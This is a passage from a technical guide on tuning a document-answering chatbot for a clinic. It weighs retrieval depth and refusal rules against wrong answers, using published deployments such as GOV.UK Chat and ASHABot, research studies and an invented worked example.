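More recent figures come from GOV.UK Chat, which uses the UK government's published guidance to answer questions. In two public pilots, more than 10,000 people asked it about 26,000 questions. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 90% accuracy and an 88% answer rate for questions within the chatbot's scope. If the accuracy figure refers to answered questions, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get no answer.

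Some of the 12 may not be false refusals, since a question can be about government services without the guidance answering it. The 9 may include partial answers, because according to the same post, "inaccurate" answers often address only part of the question. Magesh and colleagues would have counted a partial answer as correct if everything in it was true. The two evaluations therefore cannot be ranked against each other, and an operator has to decide how to score partial answers before comparing two settings.

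DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), an official record of the app pilot, lists the model as Claude Sonnet 4 and the collection as roughly 700,000 passages from 100,000 pages. Claude Sonnet 4 declined about a quarter of the answerable questions in LIT-RAGBench, so 12% unanswered is a fairly good result. The systems and questions are too different to say why the rate was lower.

The chatbot has since opened to everyone who uses the GOV.UK app. It handled more than 15,000 questions in its first weeks, and the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that it performed at the same level as in the recent pilot.

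Trust in the publisher can make a chatbot's errors more harmful. *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2024) reports that some users in early tests believed the answers could not be inaccurate because the information came from GOV.UK. People who believe this have little reason to check the linked guidance. A clinic's patients may trust its chatbot in the same way, which is a reason to choose a higher λ.

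### How people react to a refusal

In a controlled experiment, people preferred a wrong answer to no answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed each of 599 people in the United States 18 general questions with prepared replies. Some replies were correct and others contained deliberate errors. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the 18 replies were refusals.

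Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. They were most satisfied with correct answers, followed by wrong answers and then refusals. They did rate the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

A refusal without a reason scored about 1.2. Adding a reason, such as not finding enough relevant information, raised the score to 1.9 in the groups that saw two refusals, but only to 1.4 in the groups that saw four. The smaller increase could be due to chance. Giving a good reason therefore seems to help most when a chatbot rarely refuses.

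An operator who adjusts a refusal rule to maximise satisfaction ratings may therefore reward confabulation. The participants never had to act on the answers. A patient who arrives for a gastroscopy after following the wrong fasting advice would probably rate that answer lower.

In this experiment, occasional refusals did not harm the chatbot's overall ratings, which were about the same in every group, although people with a strong dislike of uncertainty preferred the version that never refused. Refusals did not improve trust either, as participants did not consider the remaining answers more accurate.

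Longer use may change that. Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024), in *ASHABot*, interviewed community health workers in India who had used a chatbot in their work for two months. The workers generally trusted its answers, especially because it told them when it could not answer. The study had only 20 workers and no comparison group, but the workers were asking about real cases.

Ratings do not show whether people leave after a refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated this effect from two large collections of chat logs. Because of random sampling, a model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared what users did next in the two cases, adjusting for the content of the request. In seven of the thirteen combinations of model and log with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage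 points. The other six showed no clear effect.

These results transfer poorly to a clinic. Kireyev studied requests with some risky content, which models decline mainly for safety reasons. A further message is also not always a good sign in a document chatbot. A patient who learns that the limit is six hours has no reason to write again, while one who gets a refusal may try three different wordings. The clinic would learn more by recording how often patients reword a declined question, whether the new wording gets an answer, and how many then telephone.

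Kireyev also cites a 2020 study by Li and colleagues, in which about 45% of the people who permanently abandoned a chatbot did so after a single failure to move the conversation forward. That sequence alone does not prove that the failure caused them to leave.

So far, the penalty score has given a refusal zero points. If refusals do harm of their own, an operator can subtract c points for each, where c is the harm measured in usable answers. With the service's pages, GPT-4 would then score 22 − 40c and GPT-3.5 would score 28 − 2λ − 32c. GPT-4 comes out ahead only if

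λ > 3 + 4c.

If each refusal does half as much harm as a usable answer does good, λ has to exceed 5 instead of 3. No one has published a value of c for a clinic, but staff can try several and see whether their choice of setting changes. They can also lower c by making refusals more useful.

### Adding documents for the questions people ask

The best remedy depends on why the chatbot declined. The examples below are for the clinic.

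| Reason for the refusal | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| No leaflet has the answer | Iron tablets before a gastroscopy | Add the information |
| The search missed the passage | "Camera test" instead of "gastroscopy" | Improve the search or the splitting of the leaflets |
| The leaflets cover part of the question | Fasting and iron tablets in one message | Answer that part and mark the gap |
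| The question is ambiguous | "How long do I have to fast?" | Ask which procedure |
| The answer depends on the patient | "Is my blood sugar low enough?" | Refer the patient to staff |

In *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment...*, Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024) spent 24 weeks following a chatbot for cataract patients at an eye hospital in Bangalore. During that time, 318 patients and companions sent it 1,992 messages. The chatbot replied "I don't know" to 9.3% of medical questions and 23.3% of practical ones, such as those about scheduling and insurance.

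Missing information was the most common cause, accounting for 37.5% of these replies. For example, one patient asked which light yoga postures were safe after surgery. Another 29.4% concerned the patient's own case, which the chatbot could not look up.

Doctors and patient coordinators checked the chatbot's answers and corrected them where necessary. A senior surgeon then chose which corrections to add to the documents. Between the first four weeks and the last four, the share of answers that staff judged accurate and complete rose from 65.6% to 84.6%. The rate of "I don't know" replies fell by 7.84% (probably percentage points, since the paper reports the improvement in accuracy that way). The study had no comparison group, so a change in the questions could explain part of the improvement.

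Adding answers one at a time also left the collection with repeated material and conflicting recommendations from different doctors. When two passages disagree, the chatbot may refuse a question it would have answered from one clear passage. One person at the clinic should therefore approve every addition and remove what it replaces.

Much of this work can happen before launch. The ASHABot team collected 197 questions that health workers often ask and ran them through the chatbot, which could not answer 76 of them, mostly because the documents had gaps. The team then added material on those topics and repeated the process. The clinic could collect a similar list from the staff who answer its phones.

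Some refusals that look like gaps in the sources come from how the software handles documents. In GOV.UK Chat's first pilot, the chatbot sometimes could not answer because the relevant page was too long, according to UKAuthority's *GDS reports progress on GenAI chatbot for GOV.UK*. The team responded by splitting pages into smaller pieces. Writing another page on the same subject would not have solved the problem.

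### Partial answers, clarifying questions and staff

If the documents answer only part of a question, the chatbot can give that part and say what is missing. GOV.UK Chat does this, and the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) argues that a partial answer with its limits stated, or no answer, is better than a misleading one. The post does not compare error rates with and without partial answers, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

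A partial answer is different from a hedged guess. A survey of research on refusals, *Know Your Limits* (2024), uses the term "partial abstention" for replies that both decline and answer, including those in which the model says it cannot answer and then supposes what the answer might be. The clinic should allow only the first of these two replies:

- "Stop eating six hours before your gastroscopy. The leaflets do not say whether to stop iron tablets, so please ask the ward."
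- "The leaflets do not mention iron tablets before a gastroscopy, but you should probably stop them a week before."

The second reply is still a confabulation, and a patient could still follow it despite the word "probably". Nishisako and colleagues counted such hedged claims as hallucinations if they could cause harm. The clinic should score them the same way, or a model could appear to improve by adding "probably" to its unsupported advice.

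Clarifying questions help when the answer is in the documents but the request does not identify it. In GOV.UK Chat's web pilot, some people got no answer because of how they had phrased their questions. The Government Digital Service then let the chatbot ask for clarification. The agency reports an answer rate of 88% after this change but not the rate before it, so the effect of the clarifying questions is unclear. Clarifying questions also require an extra message from the user and cannot help if no document has the answer. For example, a patient asked which procedure they are having might specify a gastroscopy, only to learn that the leaflets do not mention iron. The chatbot should therefore ask only when the passages answer at least one likely meaning of the request.

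Sometimes a chatbot refuses a clear question because the software has misheard or mistranslated it. The cataract chatbot answered "I don't know" to 26.7% of spoken questions and 18.6% of questions in Indian languages, compared with about 13% of all medical and practical questions. A single overall refusal rate would hide that these users got less help.

In a pilot of ASHABot, 75 of 374 replies were "I don't know", mainly because of errors in transcription or translation. In one case the software translated "ASHA", the health workers' job title, as "hope". The team then made the chatbot show its transcription next to each refusal of a spoken question, so that users could see what had gone wrong and rephrase the question.

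A member of staff usually has to answer questions about a patient's own case. Some GOV.UK Chat users also wanted an adviser who could see their personal information, and the Government Digital Service is working on handing conversations over to departments. A simpler option is to include a contact in the refusal, as the clinic's rule does by giving the ward's telephone number. In the cancer study, 18 of the 116 refusals added something useful, such as suggesting a cancer consultation centre, although the standard instruction did not ask for this.

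ASHABot forwards each declined question to several nurses and combines their replies into one answer. The person who asked gets a reply, which can also be added to the documents. But the nurses worried about the extra work and about being held responsible for their answers. In the cataract study, staff often overlooked questions about individual patients because answering them would not improve the documents or reduce later work. These questions most needed a person, so a clinic that forwards questions should assign someone to answer them and track how long patients wait.

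The clinic can estimate the workload before it tightens a refusal rule. Suppose patients ask 1,000 questions a month, the chatbot declines 15% of them, and half of those refusals lead to a six-minute phone call. That is 75 calls, or seven and a half hours of staff time. If a third of the calls follow false refusals, staff spend two and a half of those hours on questions that the leaflets already answer. Better search or a less strict rule might save that time. For the other five hours, the clinic needs either new leaflets or someone to answer the phone.

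## Tuning retrieval depth and the refusal rule together

Better search and a looser refusal rule can both help the chatbot answer questions it would otherwise wrongly refuse, but each changes the effect of the other. When k is small, the prompt more often lacks the needed passage. A chatbot with a loose rule answers many of those questions anyway and confabulates, while one with a strict rule declines them, including questions that the leaflets do cover. Raising k therefore mostly prevents confabulations under a loose rule and false refusals under a strict one, so the best k may depend on the rule.

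### An invented example with 1,000 questions

The figures in this example are invented. Patients ask 1,000 questions, and the leaflets cover 800 of them. The search finds the needed passage for 640 of the covered questions (80%) at k = 3 and 736 (92%) at k = 10. To keep the sums simple, we assume the chatbot never answers correctly without the passage.

| Rule and depth | With the passage | Without it | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
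|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, k = 3 | 80% correct, 3% wrong | 10% wrong | 512 | 55 | 433 |
| Strict, k = 10 | 78% correct, 5% wrong | 15% wrong | 574 | 76 | 350 |
| Loose, k = 3 | 90% correct, 6% wrong | 50% wrong | 576 | 218 | 206 |
| Loose, k = 10 | 88% correct, 9% wrong | 55% wrong | 648 | 211 | 141 |

Under the strict rule, going from three passages to ten adds 62 correct answers and 21.2 wrong ones. On the penalty score, k = 3 is better if

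21.2λ > 62, or λ > 2.9.

Under the loose rule, k = 10 gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, so it is better at any λ. The extra passages cause about 28 more misreadings, but they also leave fewer questions without the passage needed to answer them, which prevents about 35 confabulations.

Suppose the clinic sets λ at 4 and starts with the loose rule and k = 3. It tests depth first and settles on k = 10. It then tests the rule, switches to the strict one and stops, with a score of 0.27 per question. The strict rule with k = 3 would have scored 0.29. The clinic could find this better combination by testing depth again, but with more settings even repeated rounds can miss the best one.

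The threshold of 2.9 also depends on how many questions the leaflets cover. With the same percentages, it would be 4.7 if they covered 950 of the 1,000 questions and 1.2 if they covered 500. At λ = 9, even the better strict combination scores 0.02, barely more than a chatbot that declines everything. A clinic in that position would benefit more from better search or a separate check than from changing k.

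### Better search under an unchanged rule

Measured results show a similar trade-off. In *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mala, Gezici and Giannotti gave three small open models the same instruction to decline when the context was insufficient. They then replaced a plain embedding search with a stronger one that merged two methods and added a reranker. The table covers 1,200 HotpotQA questions, all with answers in the collection. A judge model labelled an answer hallucinated if the supplied context did not support it.

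| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.8% → 49.3% | 9.3% → 16.0% | 52.9% → 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.9% → 46.3% | 13.4% → 16.7% | 48.7% → 37.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.3% → 9.1% | 0.4% → 30.8% | 99.3% → 60.1% |

With the stronger search, all three models declined less often and gave more answers, both correct and incorrect. The stronger search has the higher penalty score only if λ is below about 1.7 for Qwen, 2.6 for Llama and 0.3 for Gemma. A refusal rule that was strict enough for the weaker search may therefore be too loose for the stronger one, though that is no reason to keep a poor search. Mala and colleagues used one prompt throughout these runs, so their results do not show how much a stricter rule would have helped.

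The effect also varied with the documents. On 200 questions from RAGTruth, Qwen's correct answers rose slightly and its hallucinations fell slightly. On 200 questions from DROP, many of which require arithmetic, its correct answers rose from 21.0% to 24.5%, but its hallucinations rose from 35.5% to 60.5%.

Peng and colleagues found a case where the prompt changed which search was better. On MuSiQue, embedding search with a reranker and rewritten queries gave 52.2% correct answers under the default prompt, compared with 49.0% for a combination of two search methods. Under a more restrictive prompt, the first search fell to 38.2% and the second only to 44.0%. The order on unanswerable questions also reversed. With 500 questions, the three-point gap under the default prompt could be chance, but an operator who chose the first search and then tightened the prompt would have had a correct-answer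 rate about six points lower than with the second.

A strict prompt also reduces the number of correct answers more when the search often misses a needed passage. That may be why Peng and colleagues' strictest prompt reduced it far more on MuSiQue, whose questions need several passages, than on TriviaQA.

Passage length matters too, because the amount of text in the prompt is roughly k times the length of a passage. In *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* (2025), raising k consistently improved results when passage length was set to 500, but made three of the tested systems worse when it was set to 1,000.

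Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested all 32 combinations of four passage lengths, four retrieval depths (k) and a reranker switched on or off. Going from k = 3 to k = 5 put the answer in the prompt more often, but exact matches with the reference answer fell from 48% to 37%. The model, FLAN-T5-base, is small and old. The software cut its input at 512 tokens, and the question came after the passages, so long prompts may have lost the question. The results fit a technical fault like this better than a general effect of extra text, because with passages of 140 tokens, exact matches were 26% at k = 4 but 45% at k = 5. Before testing a larger k, an operator should check that the whole prompt still fits.

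### Eight rule sets for the Harry Potter books

Adjusting settings one after another can leave a chatbot worse than it began. In *Structural Limits of Guardrail Optimization in Resource-Constrained RAG*, Mohammadian and Nemati built a chatbot that answers from the seven Harry Potter novels using Qwen2.5 0.5B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor. They blocked questions whose retrieved passages fell below a similarity threshold and prompted the model to answer only from the books.

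They tested it on 175 questions. Of these, 100 should be answerable from the novels, and 50 are unrelated general knowledge. The other 25, which they call adjacent, are about the films, actors and production, on which the novels contain little information. The researchers started from a baseline with k = 8 and tried eight "rule sets", mostly changing either the threshold or the prompt and generation settings. They reran every question for each one.

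Loosening the threshold between rule sets 3 and 7 raised the share of book questions that reached the model from 38% to 82%. The share of the other 75 questions that the threshold blocked fell from 94.7% to 65.3%. Rule set 7 still blocked 86% of the unrelated questions, but only 24% of the adjacent ones, and the model answered 64% of the adjacent questions. Rule set 8 added a stricter instruction to stay within the retrieved text, but the share of adjacent questions that the model itself refused rose only from 12% to about 15%, which did not make up for the looser threshold.

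Mohammadian and Nemati then ran rule set 7 with a model three times as large. The larger model declined 41% of the adjacent questions by itself, but it also declined 16% of the book questions, compared with 1% for the smaller model. The wrong-answer figures below are estimates from the published percentages and include ambiguous replies.

| | Correct | Wrong (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 0.5B | 13 | 55 |
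| Rule set 7, 0.5B | 17 | 87 |
| Rule set 7, 1.5B | 6 | 75 |

Rule set 7 beats the baseline only if 17 − 87λ > 13 − 55λ, which requires λ below about 0.13. At λ = 1, declining every question would beat all three. The researchers chose rule set 7 because it let through the most book questions and its answers shared the most words with the reference answers. Neither measure penalises answering a question the books don't cover.

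The baseline's threshold let through 96% of the book questions and blocked 94.7% of the others. Rule set 2 blocked the same 94.7% but let through only 38% of the book questions. The decline began between the baseline and rule set 1, although the recorded changes there affected only how the model wrote its answers. The researchers suspect that someone rebuilt the passage database without recording it, but they could not confirm this. None of the later rule sets matched the baseline on both rates. The chatbot got at most 17% of its main questions right, so its results are weak evidence about better chatbots. The most useful lesson may be that an unrecorded change could mislead any operator in the same way.

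### Search and reranking in Korean legal questions

Kim and Lee (2025), in *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, tested 12 configurations, combining three search methods, two rerankers and two models. They used 1,039 questions that citizens had sent to the Korean Ministry of Economy and Finance, along with the officials' answers. The search returned 200 passages of law, the reranker ranked them, and the model received the first 20.

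With keyword and embedding results merged, the first 20 passages contained 17% of the laws the officials had cited. Reranking raised this to 29%, which the search needed 100 passages to reach without a reranker. An operator who adds a reranker should therefore test k again, since a smaller value may be enough.

For more than half of the questions, even the first 200 passages contained none of the cited laws, often because citizens described their problems in everyday words. With documents, GPT-4o matched both the officials' conclusion and their reasoning in 12.5% to 13.8% of its answers, compared with 10.4% without them.

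Kim and Lee conclude that better ranking improves answers while wider retrieval can harm them. They base the first claim on the finding that questions with better-ranked passages tended to get better answers. In GPT-4o's most favourable configuration, a ranking score 0.1 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, went with a rise in correct answers from about 14% to 16%. But easy questions may be easier both to rank passages for and to answer. When they trained the reranker on legal questions and used it with keyword search, the ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.21, yet correct answers fell slightly for both GPT-4o and EXAONE-3.5.

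The second claim is weaker. The link between wider retrieval and worse answers was statistically significant in only three of the 12 configurations. The prompt always held 20 passages, so the study did not vary k, and finding more relevant laws among the first 200 could not have overloaded the model. Kim and Lee also did not score refusals, and their judge model's verdicts were inconsistent for 43% to 61% of the answers given with retrieval.

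### A procedure for the clinic

The clinic should first divide its test questions into a tuning set and a fresh set, each with answerable and unanswerable questions. It can then proceed as follows:

1. Fix λ before looking at any results.
2. Set the temperature once, to a low value if the model allows it. Temperature sweeps have found effects too small to justify multiplying the number of tests.
3. Run every combination of a few depths and a few rules on the tuning set. Four depths and three rules make 12 combinations, or 3,600 replies to 300 questions.
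4. Choose the combination with the best penalty score, weighting answerable and unanswerable questions as they occur in real use.
5. Compare that combination with the current one on the fresh set.
6. Repeat the test after every change of model, and after any change to the search, the passage length or the collection.
7. Read a sample of declined questions every month.

The grid has to stay small because the number of combinations grows quickly. *Faster, Cheaper, Better* (2025) describes a search over seven settings, including passage length, depth, temperature and the choice of model. Four values for each would make 16,384 combinations. The refusal rule is not one of the seven settings. If no passage clears the reranker's threshold, the system in that paper still sends the model the highest-scoring passage. When the question is unanswerable, that passage may be a distractor, so a clinic that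 uses such a threshold should test what happens when no passage clears it.

When a full grid search is impractical, the operator can tune some parts separately, but should record the assumption that they do not affect each other. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (2026) tested every chosen combination of passage length and k on 500 questions for ordinary retrieval. For a more elaborate method, it tuned the search without a trained component that would have needed retraining for each combination, and stated the assumption that the search and the component were roughly separable.

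With 300 questions, the grid is better at eliminating bad combinations than at finding the best one. In the invented example, each strict combination would have a margin of error of about 0.13 or more at λ = 4. That is far larger than the 0.02 difference between the strict combinations, but much smaller than their lead of nearly half a point over the loose ones. When two combinations are this close, the clinic can reasonably choose the one with the smaller k, which makes prompts shorter and cheaper.

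The setup that scores best on the tuning set may not score best on the fresh set. *IRAH* (2026) compared automatic methods for tuning search settings, each limited to 50 configurations. On two datasets, the method with the slightly higher tuning score did not do best on held-out questions.

Published rankings can't replace testing on the clinic's own questions. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared systems on two sets of questions that the documents could not fully answer. No single configuration was best on both sets. GPT-4o replied acceptably to 67% of the simpler set but only 24% of the harder set, which required combining facts.

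Changing the model can change the results of the whole grid. Some models in GRAB-RAG lost far more answers than others under the same refusal rule, and Thakur and colleagues also saw large differences between models when they raised k. The clinic should therefore keep the model version, the prompt, k and a copy of the passage index with each set of results.

For operators who have no representative test questions, *Bandits in Prod* (Abraham, Nguyen and Devatine, 2026) proposes tuning on live requests. The program serves each request with one configuration, records a reward between 0 and 1, and favours configurations that have done well or that it has tried only a few times. The number of configurations grows with the square root of the number of requests, so 1,000 requests would allow about 31 configurations, averaging 32 requests each.

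This suits low-risk uses better than a clinic, because real patients would receive answers from the bad configurations. If the reward comes from satisfaction ratings, the program may learn to confabulate. A reward based on the penalty score would give 1 to a correct answer, 0 to a wrong one and λ/(1 + λ) to a refusal, but someone would have to grade the replies.

### Signs of a wrong setting in the logs

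A total refusal rate does not show which setting is at fault. In the invented example, the strict rule with k = 3 produces 433 refusals. The leaflets do not cover 180 of those questions, the search missed the passage for 144, and the model had the passage in its prompt but still declined for 109. Raising k to 10 cuts the refusals caused by missed passages from 144 to 54. It does not reduce those where the model had the passage, which number 125, and the leaflets do not cover the 170 other refused questions.

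To tell these cases apart, the clinic needs the ranks of perhaps the first 50 search results as well as the passages stored with each reply. Muthyam separately counts questions where the search missed the source, where the answer did not reach the prompt, and where the model failed to give the expected answer. Clinic staff can use similar categories when they read the logs.

| What the logs show | Likely cause | First change to test |
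|---|---|---|
| Refusals where the needed passage ranked just below the cut-off | k too small | Raise k or add a reranker |
| Refusals where the needed passage is nowhere in the first 50 | Poor search or splitting | Add synonyms or split the leaflets differently |
| Refusals with the needed passage in the prompt | Rule too strict | Allow answers that follow from the extracts |
| Refusals with no passages in the prompt | Similarity threshold too strict | Loosen the threshold |
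| Unsupported answers from thin sources | Rule too loose | Tighten the rule or add a check |
| Answers that mix the right passage with a distractor | k too large | Lower k or improve the ranking |
| Facts that change when the same prompt runs again | Temperature too high | Lower it |
| Text that repeats until the length limit | Temperature too low | Raise it slightly |

If the chatbot declines even though the right passage is in the prompt, the rule may be too strict, or the other passages may have interfered. Staff can rerun the question with only the right passage. If the chatbot now answers, the other passages were probably the problem, and a smaller k may help. If it still declines, the clinic should check the wording of the rule, or whether the passage makes sense without the text around it.
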